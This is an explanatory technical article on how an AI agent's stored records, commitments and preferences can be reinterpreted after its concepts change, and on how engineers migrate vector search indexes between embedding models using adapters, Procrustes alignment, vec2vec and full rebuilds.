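# Reinterpreting stored memories and values after an AI's world-model changes

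## What is lost when an agent's concepts change?

An artificial agent that works for months or years accumulates notes on what it has observed, promises it has made, and preferences about how things should turn out. It records these in the concepts it has at the time. If it later acquires better concepts, some of the old records become ambiguous or wrong, and some stop referring to anything. A person or procedure then has to translate the old records into the new concepts. People who run databases, medical coding systems and search indexes do this routinely and can measure how well it went, but there is no agreed method for promises and values.

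### The coin-collecting robot

In December 2012 Wei Dai, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's model of the house treats everyday objects such as coins as basic units. It uses something like high-school physics for the objects and some crude psychology for the people and pets. The robot's goal is a scoring rule defined over this model. One day a prankster "upgrades" the robot by replacing the model with one based on modern particle physics. The scoring rule needs a list of everyday objects with shapes and colours, which the new model doesn't contain, so the program raises an error and the robot crashes.

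Four terms describe what happened. The robot is an *agent*, a thing that acts to achieve a goal. Its picture of the house is its *world-model*, which it uses to predict its observations and the results of its actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, found the term applied to everything from learned simulators to models that generate actions, and adopted a broad definition much like this one. The *ontology* is the set of things, properties and categories in which the world-model describes the house. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, pointed out that philosophers use the same word for the study of what exists, while computer scientists use it for the way a particular system represents reality, which is the sense used here. The scoring rule is a *utility function*, which gives each possible state or outcome a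 number for how good it is for the agent. In symbols, if $O_0$ is the set of states in the old ontology, the utility function is a map $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$. The prankster gave the robot a different set of states, $O_1$, and $U$ has no value for any of them.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes how an agent faces an *ontological crisis* when it upgrades or replaces its ontology and its original goal may not be well-defined in the new one. The agent must resolve the crisis before it can plan towards its goals.

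Dai's robot has a model that somebody wrote and somebody else could swap. Many current AI systems are neural networks whose makers never wrote one, so a sceptic might reply that they have no world-model to lose. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved otherwise for agents that are good at a wide range of multi-step goals. Their procedure sets the agent either-or goals (bring about this, or else that) and observes which of the two it goes for. A competent agent heads for the likelier success, so enough of these choices reveal the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another. Take an agent that handles goals of up to $n$ steps, with a chance of success at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The estimate of $P$ is then off by at most

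$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a fifty-fifty transition and $\delta = 0.1$, that comes to about 0.24 when the agent can manage 11 steps and about 0.07 when it can manage 101. The proof assumes an agent that sees the whole state of its environment; *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it. But Richens and colleagues start from a list of states that the examiner already has. Their theorem shows that a capable agent has predictive knowledge, but it does not show which categories the agent itself uses, and those categories are what change in an ontological crisis.

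### New facts and new terms

Most learning doesn't change an agent's ontology. If the robot looks in the laundry basket for the first time and finds coins, it adds a fact to its model, and all its earlier notes keep their meaning.

Bird-watchers call a species they see for the first time a "lifer", and one added to their list by a change in classification, without a new sighting, an "armchair lifer". *Armchair Lifers* (Birds Outside My Window, 2025) describes how a birder opened a life list on 30 October and found that it had jumped from 1,569 species to 1,574. The list is kept on eBird, a database of sightings connected with the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. The sightings were the same as the week before, but eBird (2025) had just revised its classification and now divided them into more species. Anyone who saw only the two totals would have inferred that the birder had seen five new species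 that week.

An agent's concepts can change without changing its predictions. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that predict exactly the same observations using different hidden variables, and gives conditions that guarantee a translation from one set of concepts to the other. Without such a guarantee, two models can agree about everything observable and still have no common vocabulary for a stored note.

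### How terms change

A category can split. In August 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature recognised four species of giraffe instead of one. Scientists had treated giraffes as a single species for more than 260 years, and as Zimmer (2025) reported in the New York Times, conservation biologists must now evaluate each of the four separately. Preliminary data suggest that three are threatened with extinction. An old record of how "the giraffe" is doing contains only one assessment where four are now needed.

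Several categories can also merge. In 2024 eBird combined three species of finch, the Lesser, Hoary and Common Redpolls, into one. Each old record has exactly one place to go after a merger, but discarding the old distinction does harm if someone later needs it. eBird guards against this by keeping each former species as a group under the new one, so an old Hoary Redpoll sighting is now labelled "Redpoll (Hoary)".

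Sometimes a category disappears, as when Bulgaria adopted the euro on 1 January 2026 and the lev ceased to be its currency. This is a mild case because the lev has a successor and an official exchange rate. In a harsher example from Pärnpuu, a system has the goal of locating its user's sister and then learns that the user has no sister. *Ontological Crisis*, LessWrong's reference entry on the subject, gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear human case. Dai doubted that this was a severe crisis, if it was one at all, because removing gods from a picture that also contains oneself, other people and plain matter leaves the rest unchanged. On this view, the size of a crisis depends more on how many other categories survive than on how important the missing one was.

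An agent can discover that things it treated as basic are made of smaller parts. LessWrong's *Ontology identification* describes an agent with the goal of making diamonds, whose world-model treats carbon atoms as basic units. The agent then learns nuclear physics, in which a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons. The diamonds still exist, and the common-sense response is to let "carbon" refer to atoms with six-proton nuclei. Attaching a goal term to whatever has taken over its role is called *rebinding*. Dai's robot needed to do the same, since its coins still existed and had always been made of particles. But the discovery also splits the category, because the new description distinguishes kinds of carbon that the old one did not. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so the agent has to decide whether a diamond made of it counts.

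A new category can also appear. Suppose the robot's owner stops using cash and pays by phone, so small sums now build up as a balance in an app. The robot's goal covers coins under the sofa, but the designers didn't specify whether the balance counts as spare change, because no such balance existed when they wrote the goal.

### Records, commitments and preferences

How much damage any of these changes does depends on what the stored item was for. The nearest established scheme separates an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) illustrates it with a student who believes that he has passed all his examinations, learns that he failed one, and revises in turn his belief, his desire and his plan of study. The old belief is kept and marked as valid until he learned of the failure. The example shows how one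 revision leads to the next, but the student only learns a new fact, and the meanings of "examination" and "failed" don't change. An intention is also less binding than a promise, because the student can drop his study plan without asking anybody.

A *record* is a statement of what someone observed. A faithful translation keeps what the observation supported and adds nothing. For example, the wading bird once called the whimbrel is now classified as two species, Eurasian and Hudsonian. Changing an old "whimbrel" record to "Hudsonian Whimbrel" may add a claim the observer never made, while changing it to "wading bird" discards detail. eBird's entry "Eurasian/Hudsonian Whimbrel" preserves exactly what the observer claimed.

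Preserving a *commitment* means preserving what one party promised and to whom. When Bulgaria replaced the lev with the euro, it had to carry over every loan, deposit and wage, at a rate the European Union set at 1.95583 leva to the euro. *Currency Conversion*, a notice from the Bulgarian bank Fibank to its customers, cites a "principle of continuity" under which contracts that mention the lev remain valid and in effect, and nobody has to sign a new one. The parties and the value owed stay fixed while the unit changes. But the exchange rate doesn't determine which party benefits from rounding, so someone had to decide. A monthly wage of 2,000 leva converts to €1,022.5838, which ordinary rounding would make €1,022.58. Novinite, a Bulgarian news site, gives the figure as €1,022.59, because a special rule rounds wages up whenever the third decimal is above zero. The official leaflet from the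 Ministry of Finance and the Bulgarian National Bank explains that wages are to be rounded in the employee's favour.

A *preference* ranks one thing above another, and that ranking has to survive when the agent's concepts change. The numbers in a utility function matter less, since doubling all of them changes no choice. If the agent ranked diamond above graphite, it should still rank whatever diamond turns out to be above whatever graphite turns out to be. But the old ranking doesn't settle comparisons that the old concepts could not express, such as carbon-14 diamond against ordinary diamond. LessWrong's *Ontology identification* draws a moral parallel with chimpanzees. People are used to caring about whole human minds. Once "person" is defined by brain regions and particular abilities, a chimpanzee has some of these and lacks others, so whoever writes the new definition is making a moral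 decision about how much chimpanzees matter, even if the change looks technical.

A record can also stay ambiguous forever with little harm, and "Eurasian/Hudsonian" is a good final answer. But a commitment falls due on some date, and a preference has to rank the options whenever the agent must choose between them. An agent that leaves the matter open will still act on one option or the other.

### Loud and silent failure

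Dai's robot stopped when it failed, and its owner would have noticed the coins piling up. In a silent failure, the system instead produces a confident wrong answer, and the processes that depend on that answer keep running.

Country codes provide a real example. The ISO 3166 standard gives each country a two-letter code, and "CS" once meant Czechoslovakia. After the country divided, its successors received the codes CZ and SK, and CS went onto a list of superseded codes. Serbia and Montenegro later asked for it. Mark (2003), in *The ISO 3166 code CS*, a message to a mailing list on language tags, reproduced a complaint from John Clews, who called the reuse unprecedented. Software combines country codes with language codes, and a participant in the same thread asked whether "en-CS" now meant English in Serbia and Montenegro or English in Czechoslovakia. Constable (2005), in *Use of "CS" for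 'Serbia and Montenegro'*, wrote that users had lived with the ambiguity for a year and a half, and noted that the current online table showed only the newer meaning. A program that looks up a tag from 1990 in that table gets the wrong country without an error.

The same thing can happen to a goal. In the diamond example, the world-model stores carbon as object type 6. If a later model happened to use 6 for something else, the utility function would still return numbers, and the agent would still work hard to raise them. LessWrong's entry on *Ontological Crisis* warns that such changes in an advanced AI could go undetected until they cause harm. A crash can also do harm, especially in a system that people depend on, but it at least makes the fault easier to find.

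### Whether anyone kept the evidence

An agent could still interpret an old "CS" if it knew the date on which somebody wrote it. That date belongs to the *source evidence*, the original material (a document, a conversation, a patient's chart) from which someone made the stored item. Zhu's account of an agent shows why this material stays useful after the model changes. In that account, the agent's history is the sequence of its observations and actions, while the states behind the observations belong to its model. A new model replaces the states but leaves the history unchanged, so an agent that kept its history can reread it in the new terms. An agent that kept only its old descriptions needs a *translation map*, a rule that relates the categories of one ontology to those of another, and such a map cannot restore details that the old descriptions left out.

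eBird's procedure for splits depends on this at every step. If the observer noted a subspecies, the record moves automatically to the new species that contains it. If not, eBird looks at the place. A whimbrel in Thailand becomes Eurasian and one in British Columbia becomes Hudsonian, since the other species would be a rare stray there. In western Alaska, where either is possible, the record becomes "Eurasian/Hudsonian" and waits for the observer or a reviewer to refine it, which is easier when there is a photograph. None of the people who typed in a location did so in order to tell two whimbrels apart. It was simply there to be used.

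Kept evidence helps only if it captured the feature that now matters. The 2025 revision also split the Warbling Vireo, a small North American songbird, into an eastern and a western species. The two look almost identical and differ most clearly in their song, which is usually heard in the breeding season. A sound recording from June can show which species an old record refers to, but a good photograph of a silent bird migrating through Mexico may leave the record as uncertain as the name alone would.

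## Why do stored vectors stop matching after a model upgrade?

Many AI systems keep documents and notes in a store that they search by meaning instead of by exact words. A model first turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers (a vector), so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. What the numbers represent depends on the model that computed them, so it changes when a new model is used. Search is a convenient case to start with because an engineer can count how many queries still bring up the right document.

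### From a document to a search result

To build the store, software cuts the documents into passages, and the model embeds each one. The model gemini-embedding-2 produces 3,072 numbers per input by default, according to Google's developer guide *Embeddings*. The software then puts the vectors into a *vector index*, a store that can quickly find the vectors nearest to a given one. Each vector has an identifier that points back to its passage. To avoid comparing a query with every vector, large indexes usually link each vector to some of its neighbours and follow the links towards the query. This is fast but can miss a match.

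When someone asks a question, the same model embeds the question, and the index looks for stored vectors that point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(q,x)=\frac{q\cdot x}{\|q\|\,\|x\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The index returns the highest-scoring passages, often ten, to the user or to a language model that writes an answer from them. The search uses only the vectors and ignores the stored text. If the vectors don't fit the query, the right passage can sit unharmed in the database and never come up.

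### Two good models, two sets of coordinates

A single number in an embedding means nothing alone. Training typically rewards a model for making the vectors of related items similar and those of unrelated items dissimilar. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out what follows for models that match images with captions. Multiply every vector by the same orthogonal matrix $Q$ (a rotation or reflection, with $Q^\top Q=I$), and all the similarities stay as they were:

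$$(Qx)\cdot(Qy)=x^\top Q^\top Q\,y=x\cdot y.$$

Nothing in training therefore favors one orientation, so it depends on chance factors such as the random starting values. According to *Word Embeddings* (2020), even two runs of the same method on the same texts produce vectors with different orientations. Searching within either run's vectors gives good results, but scores between a query from one run and a document from the other are meaningless.

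Suppose an old index stores document A at $(1,0)$ and document B at $(0,1)$. The new model rotates every vector by 90 degrees anticlockwise, so it would put A at $(0,1)$ and B at $(-1,0)$. It embeds a question about A as $(0,1)$, which scores 0 against A's stored vector and a perfect 1 against B's, so the index returns B. It embeds a question about B as $(-1,0)$, which scores −1 against A and 0 against B, so the index returns B again, which is correct only by luck. Rotating each query back by 90 degrees makes both searches return the right document.

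Google says the embedding spaces of gemini-embedding-001 and its successor are incompatible, and it tells customers who upgrade to re-embed all their data. An index built with one model will still accept queries from the other without an error message, because both produce vectors of 3,072 numbers by default.

*Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation* (Yang and Feng, 2026) measured how bad such a mismatch can be. The TESSERA model summarises a year of satellite observations of each ten-metre square of land in 128 numbers, and users train their own classifiers on those numbers. Yang and Feng trained a classifier on version 2 vectors to distinguish four types of land cover. It was right on 93.7% of test points when given version 2 vectors and on 6.1% when given version 1.1 vectors. Random guessing would average 25%. After a small neural network translated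 the version 1.1 vectors, the unchanged classifier was right on 91.7%.

### Distinctions the old vectors lack

Translation can work only if the old vectors contain the necessary information. Suppose the old model embeds a sentence by averaging a fixed vector for each word. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" then get the same vector, say $(1,0)$. A new model that accounts for word order puts them at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

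A map that converts the stored vectors has only one output for the input $(1,0)$, so it must send both documents to the same point. The point with the smallest squared error is the midpoint, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which scores equally against both queries. Translating the queries into the old space also fails, because the two documents have the same stored vector and tie on every query. The old record of "the giraffe" had the same defect once biologists recognised four species. The remedy is *re-encoding*, which means computing new embeddings from the source documents with the new model, and it is possible only if someone kept those documents.

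Real models seldom give two different texts identical vectors. More often, the old vectors are so close together that a small translation error can swap them.

### Four problems called "embedding drift"

Engineers use "embedding drift" for several faults that need different repairs, including the model replacement described so far. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) shows how to detect a replaced model by encoding the same queries with two versions of a model, searching one index with both, and counting how many of the top ten results agree. Versions 1 and 1.5 of the BGE model shared only 48–64% of their results, and versions 1 and 1.5 of the GTE model, which differ in architecture, shared none.

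Changing the preprocessing can do similar damage even when the model stays the same. Google's newer model expects an instruction before the text, such as "task: search result", and a query has to use the format that goes with its documents. Customers must rescale shortened vectors from Google's older model, while the newer one rescales them automatically. In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) specify such choices in a written "contract" for each model. It covers the prompt, the model's revision, the padding that brings texts to equal length, and the way the model combines many internal vectors into one. They also check that padding leaves a vector unchanged and that each document, used as a query, retrieves itself. Mismatches can still occur. Yang and Feng found that some of their stored version 2 vectors differed from the same vectors read afresh from the released files,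 and they could not find out why.

An index can also hold vectors from two models, usually because someone is re-encoding a large collection gradually. A new query can be compared properly with the new vectors, but its similarity scores against the old ones are meaningless, so a document can be missing from the results just because it hasn't been re-encoded yet. Labelling each vector with the name of its model reveals the mixture, whereas an unlabelled vector is ambiguous. Translating the old vectors into the new model's space doesn't fully solve the problem, because good matches might typically score 0.8 in one group and 0.5 in the other, and the first group would then fill the results. *PoTAS* (2026) addresses this by aligning the similarity scores of the two groups.

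In the remaining case, the model stays fixed and the corpus changes. *Still Fresh?* (2026) compared snapshots from 2024 and 2025 of the technical documentation around LangChain, a software toolkit, and found a shift in where the relevant documents were. Running the same questions against both snapshots reveals such a change, but a language model's answers also vary between runs. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) therefore compared two independent responses at each corpus size to separate the effect of the corpus from chance. The vectors remain comparable throughout, so an adapter would be the wrong repair. The system has learned new facts in its old terms, like the robot that finds coins in the laundry basket.

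An engineer can quickly distinguish most of these cases by embedding a few hundred stored documents again with the current software and comparing each result with the stored vector. If they all match, the cause is probably in the corpus. If only some match, the index is probably mixed. If none match, either the model or the preprocessing has changed, and a log of the settings should show which.

### Learning a map from examples

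An *adapter* is a learned function that converts embeddings of one model into the space of another. To train one, an engineer needs pairs: the same document embedded by both models. Let $x_j$ be the new vector of document $j$ and $y_j$ its old vector. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, trains a function $g$ on $n$ such pairs to minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|g(x_j)-y_j\|^2,$$

and then applies $g$ to each incoming query. The index stays as it is.

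The simplest map is a shift. *Query Drift Compensation* (2025) estimates how far an updated model has moved the queries and subtracts that shift. But one shift for all queries cannot undo a rotation, because a rotation moves different vectors differently. In the two-document example, A moved by $(-1,1)$ and B by $(-1,-1)$.

*Orthogonal Procrustes* is the standard method for finding the best rotation or reflection. Put the new vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$ and the old ones as the columns of $Y$, and solve

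$$\min_{R^\top R=I}\;\|Y-RX\|_F^2,$$

where the norm adds up the squares of all the entries. Because $R$ changes no lengths, expanding the square leaves a single term that depends on $R$, and the task becomes to maximise the trace of $RXY^\top$. The singular value decomposition writes $YX^\top$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries $\sigma_i\ge 0$. Substituting this gives

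$$\operatorname{tr}(RXY^\top)=\sum_i \sigma_i Z_{ii},\qquad Z=U^\top RV.$$

Since $Z$ is also orthogonal, none of its entries can exceed 1, so the sum is largest when $Z=I$. The solution is therefore $R=UV^\top$. In the two-document example, $Y$ is the identity matrix and the formula gives exactly the reverse 90-degree turn.

For some models, a rotation is nearly enough to align their vectors. Gupta and colleagues studied independently trained models from the CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA families, each of which embeds images and texts in a shared space. After they subtracted the average vector, a single orthogonal map closely aligned two models' vectors. They fitted the map on images alone, and it also aligned the texts.

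A *low-rank affine* map can also stretch, squeeze and shift:

$$g(x)=CD^\top x+t,$$

where $C$ and $D$ are matrices with $d$ rows and only $r$ columns. With $d=768$ and $r=64$ the map has about 99,000 adjustable numbers, against 590,000 in a full matrix, but it forces every query through 64 dimensions. A small neural network can bend the space too. Vejendla's version keeps the original vector and adds a correction,

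$$g(x)=x+W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+c_1)+c_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to 256 intermediate values. Vejendla fits these two maps by gradient descent, and sometimes adds a separate scaling factor for each coordinate of the output.

A converted vector can be closer to the true one and still be less useful. Yang and Feng trained two converters from TESSERA 1.1 to 2 and tested both in places that were in neither training set. The converter trained on the original set of sites produced vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.902 to the real ones, compared with 0.875 for the converter trained on the new set. Yet the classifier was right on 59.7% of points with the first and 78.4% with the second. One possible reason is that an average error counts every dimension equally, while a small shift across a classifier's boundary changes the answer. The test covered only four sites,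 so the size of the gap is uncertain. They also found that converting version 1 to version 2 by way of version 1.1 gave larger errors than converting directly, so stacking a new adapter on the old one at each upgrade may be less accurate than training a direct one.

### How well Drift-Adapter works

Vejendla tested the three kinds of adapter on three text collections and one image collection, each with a million items. The text upgrade replaced MiniLM with MPNet, and the image upgrade replaced a smaller CLIP model with a larger one. Each adapter learned from 20,000 pairs, or 2% of the collection, and 10,000 separate items served as queries. The target for each query was the ten items that the new model would return after a complete re-encoding. The table shows each method's recall as a share of the recall from complete re-encoding.

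| Collection and upgrade | No adapter | Procrustes | Low-rank affine | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (MiniLM to MPNet) | 0.652 | 0.974 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| DBpedia-14 (MiniLM to MPNet) | 0.589 | 0.968 | 0.979 | 0.990 |
| Emotion (MiniLM to MPNet) | 0.723 | 0.953 | 0.967 | 0.984 |
| LAION images (CLIP B/32 to L/14) | 0.635 | 0.942 | 0.961 | 0.978 |
| AG-News (GloVe to MPNet) | 0.213 | 0.587 | 0.632 | 0.715 |

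Vejendla summarises recovery after ordinary upgrades as 95–99%, though Procrustes fell slightly short of that on images. The adapters added less than 10 microseconds to a search that takes about half a millisecond. On AG-News, 5,000 pairs were enough for the network to pass 0.97.

GloVe, the old model in the last row, is a table of word vectors, which Vejendla averaged to represent each text. This is the model in the "dog bites man" example, so probably no adapter could recover all of the missing 28.5%. The smaller losses on AG-News followed a similar pattern, falling on articles at the border between two topics, such as the business side of sport, and on queries with rare names. A single adapter also works less well when different parts of a collection move in different ways. In an artificial test of this, one adapter recovered 0.85, while two specialised adapters averaged 0.94.

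These scores measure agreement with the new model's own results, and nobody judged whether the documents were relevant. The adapter is trained to output the old model's vector for the same text, so a perfect adapter would reproduce the old model's results. Users gain only if the adapter beats keeping the old model. Zhao and colleagues made that comparison in November 2026, and the adapters mostly did worse.

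The "no adapter" column is also puzzling, because MiniLM's vectors have 384 numbers and MPNet's have 768. They can't be compared directly without padding or projection, which Vejendla describes only for GloVe. The claimed hundredfold saving in computing is uncertain too, because the paper gives the time for re-encoding a million texts as about 100 GPU-hours in one place and 0.5 to 1 in another.

An engineer who still has a sample of the stored documents can get the pairs of old and new vectors needed to train an adapter without running the old model. The index already contains the old vector of every document, so the engineer only has to embed the sample with the new model. Vejendla nevertheless lists the loss of the old model as an obstacle to training an adapter.

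### Training a new model to fit the old index

Developers can also build compatibility into the new model. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, did this for face recognition, where a system compares a new photograph with a gallery of stored vectors. In their strict definition, a new vector must lie at least as close as the old one did to old vectors of the same person, and at least as far from old vectors of everyone else. Checking every pair is impractical, so they also use a weaker criterion. If $M(a,b)$ is the accuracy with queries from model $a$ and a gallery from model $b$, they require

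$$M(\text{new},\text{old})>M(\text{old},\text{old}).$$

The obvious method is to penalise the new model for every departure from the old vectors, and it failed this test. Shen and colleagues instead reused the old model's classifier, the final layer that had learned to name the person from the vector. They froze it and trained the new embedding model $\phi$ to work with both classifiers:

$$L=L(w_{\text{new}},\phi)+\lambda\,L(w_{\text{old}},\phi).$$

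Here $w_{\text{new}}$ and $w_{\text{old}}$ are the two classifiers, each term measures how badly one of them classifies the new vectors, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to compatibility. The new model can move a face's vector within the region that the old classifier assigns to that person, but the loss penalizes moving it outside.

Shen and colleagues reported little loss of accuracy, but *Darwinian Model Upgrades* (2022) found that compatible models did significantly worse than unconstrained ones once both the queries and the gallery used the new vectors. One would expect this if the old model drew some distinctions badly and the new one had to preserve them.

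Several methods try to avoid that work. *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings* (2022) trains each new model together with a lightweight function that converts its embeddings into the previous version's. Chaining these functions can reproduce the embeddings of any earlier version. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) trains only an adapter on the finished model's output, with extra loss terms that preserve the structure of the new embeddings.

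*Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems* (Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to prepare for an upgrade by storing a second learned vector of "side-information" alongside each image's embedding from the old model. A later transformation uses both vectors to predict the new model's embedding, so the new model can be trained without any compatibility constraint. This is a compromise between keeping the original image and keeping only its embedding, since developers store some extra detail without knowing which distinctions the next model will encode.

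### Translating without any pairs

The hardest case is an index whose documents and model are both gone. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that needs neither. It relies on the conjecture that good text models arrange meanings in roughly the same shape, which would let it line up two spaces by shape alone.

Vec2vec passes an old vector through an entry network $E_{\text{old}}$, a shared network $T$ and an exit network $D_{\text{new}}$, so the translation is $F=D_{\text{new}}\circ T\circ E_{\text{old}}$. A matching set of networks translates in the other direction. Four training terms replace the missing pairs:

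- An adversarial term trains other networks to tell translated vectors from real ones, and trains the translator to defeat them.
- A reconstruction term requires that a vector sent into the shared space and back to its own space comes out unchanged.
- A cycle term requires the same of a vector translated into the other model's space and back.
- A geometry term keeps the similarities between pairs of vectors the same after translation.

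Jha and colleagues trained a translator between embedding models on two sets of a million embeddings, made from different passages of the same collection. They then translated vectors from one model and searched for each one's counterpart from the other model among 8,192 candidates. The nearest candidate was correct 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of text models. Without translation, the rate was about zero for models built on different base networks, but models built on the same one (BERT) matched almost perfectly. Some upgrades therefore need much less repair than others.

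The method is fragile. Removing the cycle term or the geometry term cut the success rate for one pair of models from 91% to zero, and training was so unstable that Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. The rate was 81% with 50,000 embeddings from the old model instead of a million, and 1% with 10,000. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces the adversarial training with a simpler procedure. It groups each model's vectors into clusters, matches clusters between the models by how similar each is to the others in its own model, then fits a Procrustes rotation to the result and refines it repeatedly. Dar reports equal or better alignment from 60,000 samples on an ordinary processor.

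Vec2vec also makes an abandoned index a privacy risk. Jha and colleagues used only translated vectors to recover some information about up to 80% of a sample of company emails, depending on the models. But recovering the gist of an email is much easier than recovering each distinction in it. On medical records, which are very different from the Wikipedia passages used in training, the rate of correct matches ranged from 100% for two closely related models to 1% for others. Jha and colleagues could measure these rates because they had the records. Someone with only the old vectors would get a full set of translations whether the match rate was high or low, and would have no documents to check them against.

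## Is it better to translate old vectors or to compute them again?

If an index's source documents still exist, it is usually better to compute the vectors again, and anyone who wants to switch off the old index eventually has to. The best evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who in November 2026 compared six ways of changing the embedding model behind a search system. They tested sixteen pairs of old and new models, mostly on a million passages from MS MARCO, a standard set of search questions with passages that people have marked as relevant. Two of the tests used 45,773 Python functions instead. They then reran ten of the pairs, plus a control in which the model stays the same, on 100,000 Wikipedia passages from the Natural Questions benchmark.

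### Rebuild, adapter or window

The standard method is a *blue-green rebuild*, which keeps the old index in service while building a new one. In a tutorial from Qdrant, a vector database company, the operator creates an empty collection for the new model and starts writing every new or changed document to both the old and new collections. A background job embeds the text of the old documents with the new model and adds the results to the new collection. Users keep searching the old collection until the job finishes, when the operator redirects their searches to the new one.

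If someone deletes a document after the job has read it but before the job has written it to the new collection, the job adds the document back. Newer versions of Qdrant can store the old and new vectors on the same record, so one deletion removes both. Zilliz, in *migrate to a new embedding model*, also recommends a second vector field and advises against mixing two models' vectors in one field.

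An adapter keeps the old index in use by converting each new query.

*Window re-ranking*, which the software package EmbedFlow implements, uses both the old and new models. The old model embeds the query, and the old index returns a "window" of candidates, say 50. The system embeds any candidates that don't have a new vector yet and saves those vectors for later. It then ranks all 50 with the new model and shows the user the best ten. The old index only has to get the right document into the top 50. Meanwhile, a background job embeds the documents that no query has reached.

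The other three strategies in the comparison are variants of this. One uses an adapter to find the window, one adds keyword search results to it, and one does both.

### Every document, sooner or later

Zhao and colleagues measured quality by *Recall@10*, the share of a query's relevant documents that appear in the top ten results. They scored each query once, when the system first answered it, and counted how many documents the new model had encoded by then. This kept delays from improving a slow strategy's score by giving the background job more time.

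A strategy could win only if it would eventually encode the whole collection, came within 0.01 of the new model's recall, and did at least as well as the old model. Strategies within 0.005 of the best counted as tied. Ties went to the strategy that had encoded the fewest documents so far, then to the simplest. Zhao and colleagues set both thresholds before they ran any pairs.

The finding that every complete migration encodes every document therefore follows from the rules, not the measurements. The rules require this because an operator can't switch off the old index while some documents have vectors only there. Reusing the old index changes when the work happens and how good the search is in the meantime. An operator willing to pay to run both models and keep both indexes indefinitely could leave the unpopular documents in the old index and avoid encoding them, but Zhao and colleagues didn't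 test that option.

Building a new index is slow even after every document has a new vector, but the old index's links between neighbouring vectors can speed it up. In *ResGraph*, Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that only 10–35% of a document's ten nearest neighbours under the new model were among its direct links in the old index, but 82–99% were within three links. By starting from the old links, they built a usable new index 11 to 17 times faster than the fastest ordinary method and lost at most 1.5 percentage points of recall. The method doesn't reduce the encoding work, because it needs every document's new vector before it starts.

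### From MiniLM to bge-base

One of the pairs replaces MiniLM, a small and widely used model, with the larger bge-base. On the million passages, MiniLM has a Recall@10 of 0.8335 and bge-base has 0.8805. To beat the model that is already running, an adapter has to keep at least

$$\frac{0.8335}{0.8805}=94.7\%$$

of the new model's recall. The Procrustes adapter kept 46.8%. The best of five kinds of adapter kept 64%, for a recall of about 0.56. Users would have been much better off if the operator had done nothing.

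During a rebuild, users get the old model's recall of 0.8335 until the switch. The background job had encoded only 3% of the collection by the time the system finished processing the test queries. Window re-ranking with a window of 50 brought recall within 0.0023 of the new model's almost at once, but the system had already encoded 26.4% of the collection.

Across twelve real upgrades, the share that an adapter had to keep ranged from 91.9% to 99.2%, and it is highest when the old model is already good. On a pair of models for computer code, the Procrustes adapter kept 98% of the new model's recall and still did worse than the old model, which had 99.9%. Adapters beat the old model on only one pair, an upgrade from a small to a large version of Qwen3-Embedding, and by at most 0.0044. Zhao and colleagues had declared a difference of 0.005 too small to matter.

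### Why Drift-Adapter's results look so much better

Vejendla's adapters kept 95–99% of the new model's recall, while the Procrustes adapter here kept only 47%. The missing comparison with the old model doesn't explain this gap, because both studies divided by the new model's recall. A faulty implementation is also unlikely, since the same Procrustes code reached 98% on the code models.

Vejendla's queries were documents of the same kind as those the adapters had learned from, while Zhao and colleagues fitted their main adapter on passages and then gave it search questions. This difference can be only part of the explanation, because they also trained adapters on past questions, and 64% was the best result from any training set. The models differed too, since Vejendla's MiniLM and MPNet come from the same library of models, while bge-base belongs to a different family.

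The two studies also defined correct answers differently. Zhao and colleagues used passages that people had judged relevant, whereas Vejendla used the new model's top ten. By Vejendla's standard, an adapter that imitated MiniLM perfectly could not have reached 95% on the million passages, because 21.5% of bge-base's top ten were not in MiniLM's top 50. The old and new models must agree much more closely on Vejendla's collections.

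Repeated articles may be one reason the results differ. Vejendla describes a million items sampled from the AG News training set, but that set has only 120,000 articles, so each would appear about eight times. The ten nearest items would then mostly be copies of one or two articles, which are easier to find than ten different ones. Neither study ran the other's test on its own models, so how much each difference contributed is unknown.

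### The price of a window

The cost of window re-ranking is predictable because a document needs encoding only when it first appears in a window. Suppose there are $N$ documents, each window has $K'$ of them, and $m$ queries arrive independently from a fixed mix. Let $P(d)$ be the chance that one query's window contains document $d$. The document escapes one query with probability $1-P(d)$ and all $m$ queries with probability $(1-P(d))^m$. The expected share of the collection that the system has encoded for its windows is therefore

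$$1-\frac1N\sum_{d}(1-P(d))^m.$$

Every window holds exactly $K'$ documents, so the probabilities $P(d)$ add up to $K'$ and their average is $K'/N$. The function $(1-x)^m$ is convex, which means that its average over all documents is at least its value at the average document (Jensen's inequality). The expected share therefore can't exceed

$$1-\left(1-\frac{K'}{N}\right)^m.$$

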